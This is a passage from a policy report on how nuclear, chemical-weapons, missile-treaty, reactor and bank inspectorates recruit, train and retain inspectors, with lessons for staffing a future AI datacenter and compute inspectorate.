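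Universities provide the earlier training, and the agency has little control over them. In 2000 a group of experts from US national laboratories and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency warned of a sharp fall in enrolment on nuclear engineering courses in most countries. GAO reported in 2005 that the decline had continued. Such a fall can take a decade to affect an inspectorate that hires people with a degree and five years' experience, and another decade to reverse.

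Governments also lend the agency people, equipment and laboratories through support programmes. The United States set up the first in 1977, because member states thought the agency should carry out inspections and leave research to member states. By January 2024, 23 countries and the European Commission had a programme. The agency sends the programmes specific requests, and in 2022 it was tracking 410, of which the United States had taken on 105. Germany trains inspectors to work at uranium enrichment plants, Australia has two laboratories that analyse samples, and Finland is letting the agency try out methods at an underground waste repository that Finland is building.

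In 2022, member states' voluntary payments covered the salaries of 35 "cost-free experts", who have skills the agency lacks or can't afford and stay for one to seven years. The payments also covered 24 junior professional officers, who usually stay for two years. These are effectively secondments, and they are a good way to get specialists in fields such as satellite imagery, but the agency's rules don't allow it to pay inspectors' salaries with voluntary money.

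The inspectors depend on a much larger technical establishment. A network of 26 qualified laboratories analyses their samples. In fiscal year 2022, the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency allotted $103.4 million to research, training for other countries and similar work that supports safeguards indirectly. That is nearly two-thirds of the $160.6 million that the IAEA's regular budget provided for safeguards that year. A government that copied only the inspectorate would lack the organisations that invent its instruments and teach many of its specialised skills.

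### Why the agency hires so few

The agency's budget limits how many inspectors it can employ. Since the 1980s its member states have followed a policy of zero real growth, under which the regular budget generally rises only to cover inflation. Inspectors' salaries must come entirely from that budget because the agency doesn't want inspections to depend on voluntary contributions, which a government might stop making.

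The IAEA's budget hasn't always kept up with inflation. IAEA officials told GAO that by October 2022 the agency had lost 11% of its purchasing power in little more than a year. The agency estimated that it needed a 9.9% price adjustment for 2023 to offset inflation, but member states approved 4.9%. It also has more to inspect. One new fuel plant in Japan will probably need three additional inspectors present at all times, which means employing eight or nine more people. The division that covers the region has only about 80 inspectors.

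In 2004, member states raised the agency's safeguards budget by $11.1 million, the first part of a four-year increase of $19.4 million. The agency spent the money on additional staff and new equipment. Before the increase, according to GAO, it had been unable to hire more inspectors and technicians even as its responsibilities grew.

The agency's budget limits it to 15 to 25 recruits a year, so that number is a poor guide to how fast people can be trained. The agency runs its introductory course once a year, and the class in about 2010 had only 13 people. Two courses a year with 40 people in each would produce 160 inspectors in two years.

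But money alone might not be enough. In 2004 the agency considered fewer than 10% of applicants for inspector jobs to be well qualified. If that share still held in 2016, the 250 applications would have included fewer than 25 from well-qualified people, about as many as the agency hired. To double its intake, it would have had to attract more good applicants or accept weaker ones and train them for longer.

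The 2005 report also shows the risk of an inspectorate's experienced staff leaving at around the same time. Of the agency's 75 senior inspectors and high-level managers, 38 were due to retire within five years. Some were experts in uranium enrichment, just when the agency needed them to look for secret programmes. Many of the best instructors were leaving too. Hiring took six months on average and often began only after a post was vacant, so a retiring inspector might never meet their successor.

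The agency caused some of this itself by making staff retire at 62. When it asked the United States in 2003 for an expert in analysing environmental samples, it wouldn't hire the person offered because he was already 62. The United States instead paid for him to work as a part-time consultant, at a higher cost. By 2010, an international panel had made more than 100 recommendations on the agency's staffing practices, and member states had agreed to raise the retirement age, according to the follow-up to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005). An AI inspectorate that hired several hundred people in its first two years could later lose many of them at once, particularly if their contracts were all the same length.

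According to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), the agency's largest funders, the United States and China, together account for 45% of its annual budget, roughly $250 million, and both have increasingly failed to pay on time. In June 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that it could not meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. An international AI inspectorate would probably look to the same two countries for money, and they would also be the two it most needed to inspect. It would be safer with a reserve large enough to pay its staff for a year or two.

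### How long a force of 160 would take

At the IAEA's rate of hiring, it would take between six and eleven years to recruit the 160 inspectors needed for quarterly visits to 500 datacenters, even if none of them left. Departures make it slower. If an inspectorate hires h people a year and a fraction d of its staff leaves each year, its size after t years is

(h / d) × (1 − (1 − d)ᵗ)

The table gives the years needed to reach 160. The departure rates are assumptions.

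| Recruits a year | Nobody leaves | 5% leave each year | 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.7 | 14.9 | never |
| 20 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| 25 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 9.7 |

If the inspectorate recruits 15 people a year and loses 10% of its staff each year, it levels off at 150 people and never reaches its target. An AI inspectorate could well lose more than 10% a year, since its staff would have better-paid offers elsewhere.

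The target may be too low, because it assumes that each inspector spends 150 days a year in the field. The IAEA's article from about 2010 says its inspectors generally travel for up to 100 days a year, and at 100 days each, the same visits would take 240 inspectors. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency's inspectors spent over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023. Divided among 385 people, that is about 36 days each, and at that rate the datacenter visits would take about 660 inspectors. This estimate is probably too high, because the headcount is from 2016 and the days at sites leave out travel. Still, nuclear inspectors do a lot of their work at a desk, where they prepare visits, review camera footage and help to evaluate whole countries. AI inspectors would also have desk work, such as reading logs and compute accounts.

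The length of the visits is also uncertain. The estimate allows 12 inspector-days for each datacenter visit (four people for three days). A routine IAEA inspection of a power plant can take four to ten hours, but a full inventory check at a large nuclear site can take ten inspectors one to two weeks, or 70 to 140 inspector-days.

Staff rotation makes it harder to build up experience. The agency hires inspectors on fixed-term contracts and rotates its professional staff, so recruits can't count on a lifetime career there. An inspector who left at the end of a 36-month contract would have spent six months on the course and one to two years learning the job, leaving 6 to 18 months of fully capable work. Some people stay much longer. Hilario Munyaradzi, whom the agency quotes in its 2016 article, inspected sites for eight and a half years and then trained others for five.

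A strict limit on tenure would leave an AI inspectorate with far fewer fully trained inspectors. If everyone had to leave after seven years, as they do at the chemical weapons inspectorate, a force of 160 would need about 23 recruits a year to stay the same size. If recruits took two and a half years to train fully, more than a third of the staff would be in training at any time. Rotation sends trained people back to national regulators and gives inspectors less time to become friendly with the companies they visit. But these benefits seem too small to justify a fixed limit in a new organisation's first decade, when it has no staff to spare.

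Faster hiring would leave fewer experienced people to supervise each recruit. When the IAEA adds 25 recruits to a force of 385, it has about 14 experienced inspectors for each recruit. A new AI inspectorate would have no experienced inspectors. It could borrow nuclear or customs inspectors to teach interviewing, sealing and record-keeping, and datacenter engineers to teach the equipment, but somebody would have to combine the two into a course. It would also need a working datacenter to practise in, as the IAEA needs a reactor.

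### How well the comparison with AI holds

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared arms control with AI inspection using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the inspectors came from the countries themselves 95% of the time and from an international body 4.9% of the time. In treaties among many countries, they came from an international body 47.4% of the time. For AI, the United States and China could inspect each other with people borrowed from their own agencies, while a treaty open to all countries would probably need an inspectorate that recruits and trains its own staff, as the IAEA does.

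International inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other did. The researchers would therefore have an AI treaty rely mainly on continuous monitoring, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would visit other sites if the data looked odd or a member state asked them to. The researchers want a new organisation to do this and reject adding it to the IAEA's duties.

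The IAEA's experience supports the emphasis on monitoring. At the end of 2022 it was receiving data from 1,782 cameras, electronic seals and other unattended devices at 159 facilities, and the volume of data had more than tripled since 2016. By 2025 it had approved software to review surveillance images at seven Canadian facilities, which substantially reduces the time inspectors spend reviewing them. These tools have probably helped the agency handle a growing workload on a nearly flat budget, though it still sends people to over 1,300 sites.

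Andersson Sundén and colleagues also identify three differences that make AI harder, and all of them affect training.

The clearest difference is pay. By the researchers' figures, senior machine-learning engineers at frontier developers earn roughly 4 to 37 times as much as international inspectors. Paying 160 people at the top of the inspectors' range would cost about $21 million a year. Paying them at the bottom of the engineers' range would cost $80 million, half of the IAEA's regular safeguards budget in 2022. A large government could easily afford that, but an international body whose budget has zero real growth could not.

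GAO found in 2005 that nuclear inspectors were hard to recruit, partly because of "intense competition from the private industry", and that the IAEA couldn't always offer competitive salaries to analysts. Competition could increase, since 58 power reactors were under construction at the end of 2022. The researchers think arms control recruits more easily because it draws on fields with few private employers, which is only partly right for nuclear inspectors. Still, a nuclear engineer is unlikely to have to turn down ten times the salary to become an inspector, as a machine-learning engineer might.

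Nuclear and AI inspectors also differ in what they have to judge. Much of a nuclear inspector's training concerns things that can be counted or measured, and a new AI inspectorate could teach facility inspection in a similar way. Deciding whether a model is dangerous is harder to reduce to a procedure. The IAEA faces a milder version of this problem with new reactors. Its inspectors can count the fuel rods in an ordinary reactor, but some molten salt designs use liquid fuel that flows continuously, so inspectors will need new instruments and new ways of accounting for it. AI inspectors face a similar change when they move from counting chips to determining what the chips have computed.

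The last difference is speed, since nuclear inspection methods can take many years to develop. In 2007 the IAEA proposed an automatic station for checking cylinders of uranium at enrichment plants. American laboratories worked on the measurements, and the agency formally requested a prototype in 2013 and received it in February 2022. If AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, they would have changed 7 to 30 times in those 15 years.

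If an AI inspector needed six months of training and one to two years of practice to become fully capable, the methods would probably change at least once in that time. A short refresher might be enough for people who check serial numbers and seals, but those who audit training runs or evaluate models would need much more retraining. If retraining took a sixth of everyone's field time, the force of 160 would have to grow to 192 to make the same number of visits.

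## Inspectorates built to a treaty deadline: missiles in 1988 and chemical weapons in 1997

The IAEA takes at least two and a half years to turn an applicant into a fully capable inspector. Two other inspectorates started from nothing and had only months to begin work before a treaty deadline. The United States founded its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 and sent the first teams into the Soviet Union that July. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, began training its first inspectors in January 1997 and needed some of them in the field by late June. Both met their deadlines largely by choosing people with years of experience in a related profession.

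### From signature to first inspection in seven months

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in total, and to let each other's inspectors check. The American agency's historian, Joseph Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, gives these dates:

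- 8 December 1987: Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev sign the treaty.
- 15 January 1988: Reagan orders the Defense Department to create the agency.
- 8 February: the first 42 staff report to a vacant office in Washington.
- Mid-March: the agency has identified 200 inspectors.
- 7 April: mock inspections begin.
- 1 June: the treaty enters into force.
- 1 July: the first inspectors arrive in Moscow.

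A ten-person military task force began planning a week before the signing. Its leader, Brigadier General Eugene Daniel, recalled that it had no money, staff or structure. The task force had to place the new agency in either the Defense Department, which had 3.3 million people, or the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had 188. It chose the Defense Department because a small agency would have had to borrow defence staff anyway.

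Nearly all the staff came from the armed services. Some officers had commanded missile units, some had helped negotiate the treaty in Geneva, and others had been military attachés in Moscow. Many of the noncommissioned officers were trained Russian linguists. A standard team had ten members: a chief, a deputy, at least two linguists, and specialists in missiles and other subjects.

The agency's first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, interviewed and chose every team chief himself. Most of the first 20 had at least 15 years of service, an advanced degree and good Russian. Lajoie knew there would be no time for full training or detailed guidance, so he looked for people whose judgment he could trust when they were inside the Soviet Union and out of contact with headquarters. The seven months therefore do not include most of the training, which the armed forces had been paying for since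 long before the treaty.

### Learning the treaty and rehearsing it

The recruits took an introductory course taught by treaty negotiators, Soviet specialists and senior policy officials, and the linguists also took an intensive Russian course. The main textbook was the treaty. The director of inspections, Captain David Olson, told his teams to "READ, DIGEST, MEMORIZE THE TREATY", including the protocols that set the rules for inspections.

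Lajoie then wanted mock inspections at all 31 American sites that Soviet teams would be entitled to visit. Two of his colonels recommended a delay, partly because several team chiefs weren't available, but Lajoie refused because the Senate might approve the treaty within weeks. The mock inspectors spoke Russian, put their requests only to the escort team's chief and linguists, and used the real site diagrams. They usually went through each site twice.

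Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, one of the senior escorts, thought these rehearsals were among the wisest things the agency did, because the teams could make mistakes before the real inspections began. Staff at the missile bases also learned what it was like to have strangers search their buildings. The Soviet Union rehearsed at its own sites. In an AI agreement, companies would need this practice as much as the inspectors, since few datacenter managers have had to decide on the spot which rooms a foreign visitor may enter.

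The treaty left many practical details open, and American and Soviet officials settled more than a hundred of them in three meetings between March and May. They agreed on the cameras and measuring equipment that teams could bring, the handling of aircraft, and the inspectors' right to carry a notebook, a torch and a compass. Without these agreements, a team could have lost its allotted time arguing over a camera.

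### The first sixty days

Inspectors began with a baseline inspection of every site to check the lists that the two governments had exchanged. The Soviet Union had declared 5,439 missiles, launchers and other items at 130 sites. Once an American team named a site, Soviet escorts had nine hours to take the team there, and the team had 24 hours to count and measure. Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley's team, the first to inspect a Soviet site, finished at a missile base in Byelorussia in about eight hours. Kelley and the head of the Soviet escorts then signed a report of what the team had counted.

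Twenty American teams carried out 114 baseline inspections covering 129 Soviet sites between 1 July and 29 August. The remaining site, a factory at Votkinsk, was monitored permanently instead. Soviet teams made 31 inspections in the same period.

These figures can be used to check the estimate that 160 inspectors could visit 500 datacenters every quarter. With ten people on each team, the 114 inspections amounted to 1,140 individual visits. Shared among 200 people, that was 5.7 visits each in 60 days, or about 8.6 in a quarter, but the estimate requires 12.5. At the 1988 pace, covering the datacenters with four-person teams would take about 235 inspectors. That number may be a little high because the American teams also monitored the destruction of missiles that summer, but their pace would already have been hard to sustain. At times fewer than 15 of the agency's 120 people were in Washington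 because almost everyone else was inspecting, escorting or running the field offices.

The agency had concentrated on inspectors and was seriously short of support staff. In the spring of 1988, people commonly worked 60 to 70 hours a week. The US Congress later found that the treaty was putting severe stress on staff with the necessary technical and language skills, and called for a database of qualified people inside and outside government. A government could compile a similar register of people who can inspect datacenters or audit training runs before it had an inspectorate, and doing so would cost little.

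Escorting took many people too. According to a tally published by the Federation of American Scientists, after July 1988 the agency conducted 452 inspections abroad, not counting the permanent watch, and escorted 270 foreign teams at American and European sites. If the United States and China inspected each other's datacenters, each would need escorts as well as inspectors. As further treaties followed, the agency grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, according to Harahan's encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

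### The permanent watch at Votkinsk

The factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. It still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. The United States could therefore keep up to 30 inspectors outside the gates, day and night, to make sure no SS-20s came out disguised as SS-25s. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter, measure vehicles and railcars, and have a missile's container opened eight times a year, but they could not enter the factory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the monitoring lasted thirteen years.

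The first 24 inspectors were in place at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. Two colonels, both specialists on the Soviet Union, took turns commanding the site for three or four weeks at a time, and for the first six weeks a new team arrived every 15 days. After that the agency handed most of the posts to a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, which supplied up to 23 of the 30 people, including electronic technicians, linguists, physician assistants and cooks. The site commander, deputy and treaty specialists came from the agency. Hughes won the contract only in June, after the treaty had entered into force, and had its full team on site by mid-September.

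An AI inspectorate could use contractors in the same way to manage cameras, seals and gates, with its own officers in charge. This would be safer than licensing a private auditor to reach the conclusions, although the contractor would still need to have no business with the company under inspection. The inspectorate could afford this at only a few sites, since teams of 30 at 500 datacenters would require 15,000 people.

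The equipment took much longer to arrive than the inspectors. The Americans planned to scan the railcars with a large X-ray machine that could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 while the container stayed closed. A year after the treaty entered into force, the machine still wasn't working. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish its buildings, and both sides had to be satisfied with the tests. Meanwhile the inspectors relied on their eyes, measuring tools and the right to open a few containers. Monitoring devices for AI chips could face similar delays even after engineers have built them.

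### Training the first chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons and requires states to destroy their stocks, took effect on 29 April 1997. The international body that enforces it couldn't draw its inspectors from just one country's armed forces. Its first inspector training course began on 12 January that year and ran for 20 weeks, so the convention took effect before the course had finished.

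According to the OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004), only a few of this first group of 148 candidates knew anything about chemical weapons or how to make them, and the organisation had no experienced inspectors to teach the rest. It relied on member states that had once made the weapons or knew how to protect soldiers against them. Much of the course took place in 14 countries, including China, Russia, India, France and the United Kingdom. In May 1997 the member states also adopted the OPCW's *Guidelines for the Certification of Training Courses Offered by Member States* (1997).

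The OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997) shows how tight the schedule was. After the second of the course's three modules, 32 trainees left to prepare for inspections in the United States. Another problem was that 25 of the 146 trainees counted that May came from countries that had not ratified the convention. The organisation made its first appointments only from the other 121, choosing 110 inspectors and four assistants from 45 countries and keeping the remaining seven on probation. For the next course, it accepted only citizens of countries that had joined the convention before training began.

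The advertisement for that second course required chemical industry specialists to have a degree and six or ten years of hands-on plant experience, depending on the grade. Years spent in sales or management didn't count. Weapons specialists needed at least six years' work with munitions. Trainees received 75% of base salary plus a daily allowance, and an inspector's pay started at about $53,000 to $68,000 a year after tax. The OPCW received up to 1,500 applications, and 79 passed the preliminary selection (OPCW, 1998). It could be much choosier than the IAEA, which had about 250 applicants a year in 2016.

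By 2004 the OPCW had cut the initial course to seven weeks. Twenty recruits spent four weeks on the convention, the chemistry and toxicology of the weapons, inspection procedures and confidentiality. They then had three days of safety training that US law required, five days of field exercises and six days in their own speciality. The course ended with four days at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, where they practised treating casualties and setting up a communications centre.

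A tight budget forced the cut, which was workable because new inspectors could now join teams with highly experienced colleagues. Training for investigations of alleged chemical attacks moved to a later stage. The short course still took 570 working days to develop, or more than 28 for each recruit, and about 100 members of staff helped to teach it. A new AI inspectorate should expect its first course to resemble the one in 1997, with months of training at other organisations' sites, and should leave the seven-week version for later intakes.

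### The seven-year limit

The OPCW describes itself as a "non-career organisation" and limits most professional staff to seven years. Language staff are the only professionals exempt from the policy (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023, *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*). The organisation began applying the limit in 2003 and needed about 40 new inspectors in 2004 because of the limit and ordinary departures.

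Inspectors have not left at an even rate. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) records that 35 inspectors reached the end of their terms in 2023, and 21 of them were team leaders. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the whole force at about 100. If an inspectorate of that size lost a seventh of its people every year, about 14 would leave, so departures in 2023 were two and a half times that number. The timing was also bad, because the COVID-19 pandemic had given junior inspectors fewer chances to gain field experience.

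Member states have responded with a series of exceptions. Since 2014 they have allowed the organisation to rehire former inspectors, now for up to three years and only when it can find no other qualified candidate. Rehired inspectors may fill no more than 20% of inspector posts. In 2023 member states also let up to ten staff stay for up to three more years. In March 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council went further and allowed former staff to fill as many as 20 posts at a time and serve a second seven-year term.

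Some governments had resisted that last change because they feared that rehiring former inspectors would leave fewer posts for newcomers and further disadvantage regions with few people on the staff. That concern would matter in AI too. But the steady addition of exceptions suggests that seven years is too short for team leaders. A new AI inspectorate could stagger its first contracts so that they don't all end together, and let team leaders stay longer than other staff.

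### What would carry over to AI

The missile and chemical inspectorates both started quickly because specialists already existed, the treaties listed what to check, much of the procedure was written down, and the deadline was fixed. Most of these conditions could also hold for counting AI chips.

Datacenter technicians already know the equipment, but most of them work for companies, so a government can't reassign them as the Pentagon reassigned its officers. It could start by borrowing staff from public supercomputing centres and the armed forces' own datacenters, then hire contractors for routine work. The written procedures are partly ready, since Avellar and Grunewald have drafted one for chip exports. Officials could test it in mock inspections at government datacenters without waiting for a treaty.

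Datacenter inspectors would have a simple but very long list of things to count. The invented Calder datacenter alone has 20,000 chips, whereas American and Soviet inspectors recorded 7,681 items in the whole baseline period. Missiles were also large enough to find by walking through a building. Datacenter inspectors would have to check a sample of the chips instead.

In 1988, an American team led by Commander John Williams measured a randomly chosen missile, launcher and piece of associated equipment of each Soviet type, and the other teams used those measurements as their standard. An AI inspectorate could easily do something similar by keeping a genuine server of each common model, so that recruits learn what the inside of a real one looks like before they encounter a replica.

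Auditing a training run has much more in common with inspecting the chemical industry than with counting missiles. Chemical inspectors compare purchasing, production and shipping records with what a plant declared, and estimate how much it could produce. The OPCW taught people to do this in about five months, which suggests that someone who thoroughly understands a technical process can learn to audit it fairly quickly.

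But the chemical inspectors' years of experience in plants would be hard to match in AI. Chemical engineering is an old profession with employers in many countries, while only a small number of companies have trained frontier models. A deadline can make a government start hiring, but it doesn't increase the number of people with six years' experience of training large models. Chemical inspectors also know what to look for from the OPCW's lists of chemicals, while an auditor enforcing a ban on some kinds of AI research might have no such list.

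A government facing a deadline should therefore split the work. It could realistically send teams to count chips within a year of deciding to, if it had legal access and could borrow the technicians. It could also check compute accounts early, because accountants and datacenter engineers can do much of that work together. The harder judgments about code and experiments would have to wait for a small group of experts, and the government should start looking for them before it has a treaty to enforce.

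### Who inspects, and who has to train them

The missile inspectors worked for one of the two parties to the treaty, while the chemical weapons inspectors work for an institution. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), from a two-day research sprint organised by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, sorts the 99 treaty mechanisms that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used and separates bodies created by a treaty from those that already existed.

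| Who inspects | Treaties between two parties | Treaties among many parties |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% (58 of 61) | 53% |
| A body the treaty created | 5% for both kinds of institution together | 26% |
| An existing outside body | (included above) | 21% |

The pattern is clear, but it rests on fewer independent cases than the 99 mechanisms suggest. By this team's count, they come from only 31 agreements, and a single detailed treaty can supply several. The figures also describe what negotiators wrote down, which may differ from what inspectors later did. Institutions hold 9 of the 13 rights to carry out a challenge inspection, in which one state asks for a check on another that it suspects of cheating. Yet the OPCW (2025) reports that no state has requested one under the chemical weapons convention since it took effect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual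 computing data trigger such inspections automatically, so that nobody has to make the accusation.

Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with direct government oversight of AI labs and preparing an international inspectorate for later. That is sensible, but the data support it only indirectly, because they concern states that inspect one another. A government that inspects its own companies has legal powers that no treaty partner has.

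Past bilateral treaties suggest that the United States and China would each train their own inspectors. Each could then use people with security clearances and keep its methods secret, but would also need linguists. Twenty teams organized like those of 1988 would need at least 40 linguists, and those who read code comments and staff messages would need technical vocabulary that few interpreters have. The two governments would still have to agree on equipment and procedures, so joint rehearsals would help.

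An institution inspecting for a treaty among many countries would have to train its own staff. It would own no large datacenter and build no frontier models, so it would have to borrow training sites, as the OPCW did in 1997. Many countries could host practice in counting chips. For training in auditing, the institution would depend on the few countries and companies that train frontier models, so inspectors would be taught by the parties they were going to inspect. The institution should at least write the syllabus and set the exams itself, and have recruits train in more than one of the countries that train frontier models.

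## Inspectors of nuclear plants and banks in the United States

American nuclear inspectors and bank examiners spend years with the same private companies, whereas arms inspectors usually visit a site and leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Federal bank examiners check whether banks are sound, and some work full-time on one large bank. Recruits to these jobs take two to four years to qualify, so losing them to the companies they inspect is expensive.

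### What a resident inspector does

Each operating plant has at least two resident inspectors. They live nearby, work from an office on site and can walk around the plant without an escort. NRC's *Benchmarking*, which compares them with other agencies' inspectors, reports 119 in 57 places, about 4% of the agency's staff. In October 2013 there were about 148 at 67 sites, according to the agency's internal watchdog, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2021).

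A resident inspector goes to the plant's daily meetings, tours the control room and questions the operators. She reads their logs and the day's work plan, and screens staff reports of faults for anything that affects safety or suggests that standards are slipping. She can find many of these documents herself in the company's computer system. She also takes allegations from people worried about safety, responds to emergencies and writes up her findings every quarter.

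In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes to its inspections. Together with changes from 2025 and a proposal on security inspections, these cut routine inspection hours by 38%. According to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), each plant will keep two resident inspectors, who see it every day, while the teams that visit from regional offices will be smaller or come less often.

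### Qualifying in two years

Applicants normally need an engineering degree, and the NRC prefers people who have worked with commercial, government or military reactors. They join a regional office and sign an agreement to move where the agency needs them. NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) gives them 24 months to qualify, in these steps:

- **Fundamentals.** The recruit obtains access to a plant and learns how to take an allegation and what happens in an emergency.
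- **Basic phase.** The recruit practises the daily tasks at several plants under direct supervision. A manager then watches her do routine work and decides whether she is ready for a permanent site.
- **Apprenticeship.** She moves to a plant and does the everyday work alone, while the senior resident inspector teaches her the harder parts.
- **Final assessment.** At least three experienced people give her realistic problems 30 to 45 days ahead, then question her on her solutions for two to three hours.

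Only four courses are compulsory, including one on the type of reactor and one on estimating the risk of accidents. For everything else, a mentor watches the recruit perform a task and records that the recruit either met the standard or isn't ready yet. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) sets no fixed amount of practice, so an experienced engineer can move quickly. But this training takes a lot of the mentors' time, since they should travel to plants with their recruits and need relief from their own inspections.

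The NRC is less good at tracking who has qualified. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Qualification Programs* (2025) looked for the records of 148 people whose jobs required particular qualifications. It found 85 in the agency's main systems, and managers produced another 15. Of the remaining people, 41 were still in training, and no one could find records for the other seven. An earlier inquiry found that resident inspectors in one region were checking spent-fuel stores without the proper qualification.

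### Vacancies and the limit on years at one plant

From 1997 until September 2025, the NRC limited inspectors to seven years at one plant to protect their objectivity, which it defines as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards the company. The agency already knew that the limit might make it harder to keep experienced inspectors. In a 1997 paper, NRC staff reported that resident inspectors had less experience on average than in the past and that attrition had risen in each of the previous four years.

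Commissioner Christopher Hanson argued that making inspectors move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill, and in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) he voted to raise the limit to ten years. The Commission approved the change in September 2025. If all 119 inspectors stayed as long as they could, forced moves would fall from 17 a year to 12. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) also opened the job to physical scientists and let inspectors work remotely for up to three years after a tour, so they wouldn't have to move immediately.

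A longer limit may not fill the posts by itself. The Department of Energy sets no limit for the representatives at its own nuclear sites, and most stay for their whole careers, but it has still had to use contractors because it couldn't fill every job. The NRC's staffing was also improving before the new limit could have had much effect. Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffed in 2025. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) describes this as better than in previous years.

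The NRC as a whole has been slow to recruit. In fiscal year 2023 it wanted to hire 400 people and hired 281, while 199 employees left. Hiring took 148 days on average, compared with 101 across the rest of the federal government, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024). The agency recorded 161 candidates who turned down jobs, but half of the entries contained no useful explanation, so it couldn't tell how many had wanted more money and how many had found another job while they waited.

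### How a recruit becomes a bank examiner

Three federal agencies examine American banks: the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve. Recruits at the FDIC work towards a commission, the agency's formal recognition that they are fully qualified. To earn it, they complete courses, meet benchmarks on the job and pass a technical examination.

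The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2024) reports that this took about four years, and the 2026 edition gives three. The IAEA's recruits need less time, partly because they arrive with years of experience.

Many examiners leave before the FDIC has benefited much from their training. Turnover was 15.4% among examiners with two years of training, compared with 4.3% among other FDIC employees with two years' service. If 15.4% of a class left every year, 61 out of 100 recruits would remain after three years and 51 after four. Each examiner costs about $400,000 to train, according to Bank Director's *FDIC Staffing Shortages Could Impact Banks*.

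Between 2020 and 2023, only 4% to 7% of all FDIC examiners left each year, including those who retired, but annual resignations rose from 38 to 100. Moves to the private sector are only one cause of departures. In surveys of everyone leaving the FDIC, about 41% were retiring, 25.5% were going to banks or other private employers, and nearly 16% were moving to another federal agency.

Signature Bank of New York failed in March 2023. Since 2020, 40% of the posts for examining large banks in the FDIC's New York office had been empty or filled by temporary staff. The FDIC's own review concluded that vacancies and inadequate skills had made Signature's dedicated examination team slower to identify and report the bank's weaknesses. The inspector general found that some of the temporary examiners filling these posts had too little experience of large banks.

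The FDIC then shrank further. In early 2025 it withdrew more than 200 examiner jobs, as Orrick InfoBytes (2025) reported, and over the year its total staff fell by 20%, from more than 6,300 to just over 5,000. It also plans to assign fewer dedicated examiners to banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets. The FDIC expects to have enough people for the examinations the law requires, and it supervises fewer banks than it used to. But if it turned out to need more examiners in a banking crisis, training them would take years.

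### Fees and separate pay scales

Governments have two main ways to help an inspectorate compete for staff. They can make the companies it inspects fund it, and they can exempt it from the ordinary civil service pay scale. The NRC and the bank regulators have both arrangements.

| Agency | Main source of money | Who sets its budget | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Fees on nuclear companies | Congress | Outside ordinary civil service rules |
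| FDIC | Insurance premiums paid by banks | Its own board | Its own scale |
| Comptroller of the Currency | Fees on the banks it supervises | The agency | Its own scale |
| Federal Reserve | Mainly interest on securities it holds | Its own board | Its own scale |
| Department of Energy site representatives | Taxes | Congress | Mostly ordinary grades, with extra payments at some sites |

A company pays the NRC for the hours inspectors spend on its plant, and an annual fee helps cover the agency's shared costs. If a resident inspector helps at another plant, the NRC bills that plant instead. The company can't refuse to pay or choose a cheaper inspector, which makes this arrangement safer than letting a developer hire its own auditor. But hourly billing gives companies a financial reason to lobby for fewer inspections.

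Industry fees can pay for an inspectorate, but politicians can still limit its size. The NRC recovers nearly all its costs from industry, but Congress decides how much it can spend, and kept its budgets tight for years before its hiring drive in 2023. A government shutdown in late 2025 also kept it from completing its planned inspections. The FDIC doesn't need Congress to approve its budget, but it lost a fifth of its staff during a year of government-wide hiring freezes and paid resignation offers. To protect an inspectorate's staffing, a law would have to guarantee its power to hire as well as its income.

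A separate pay scale lets an agency pay more for scarce skills. Congress gave the bank regulators this freedom in 1989 and told them to keep their pay comparable so that they wouldn't hire away each other's staff. The NRC has a special salary table for resident inspectors and may pay them an extra 15% of their basic pay each year to keep them. When they move to a new site, they may also receive a one-time payment of 15% to 50% of their annual pay, depending on the location. The NRC included these payments in a 2026 job notice for trainees.

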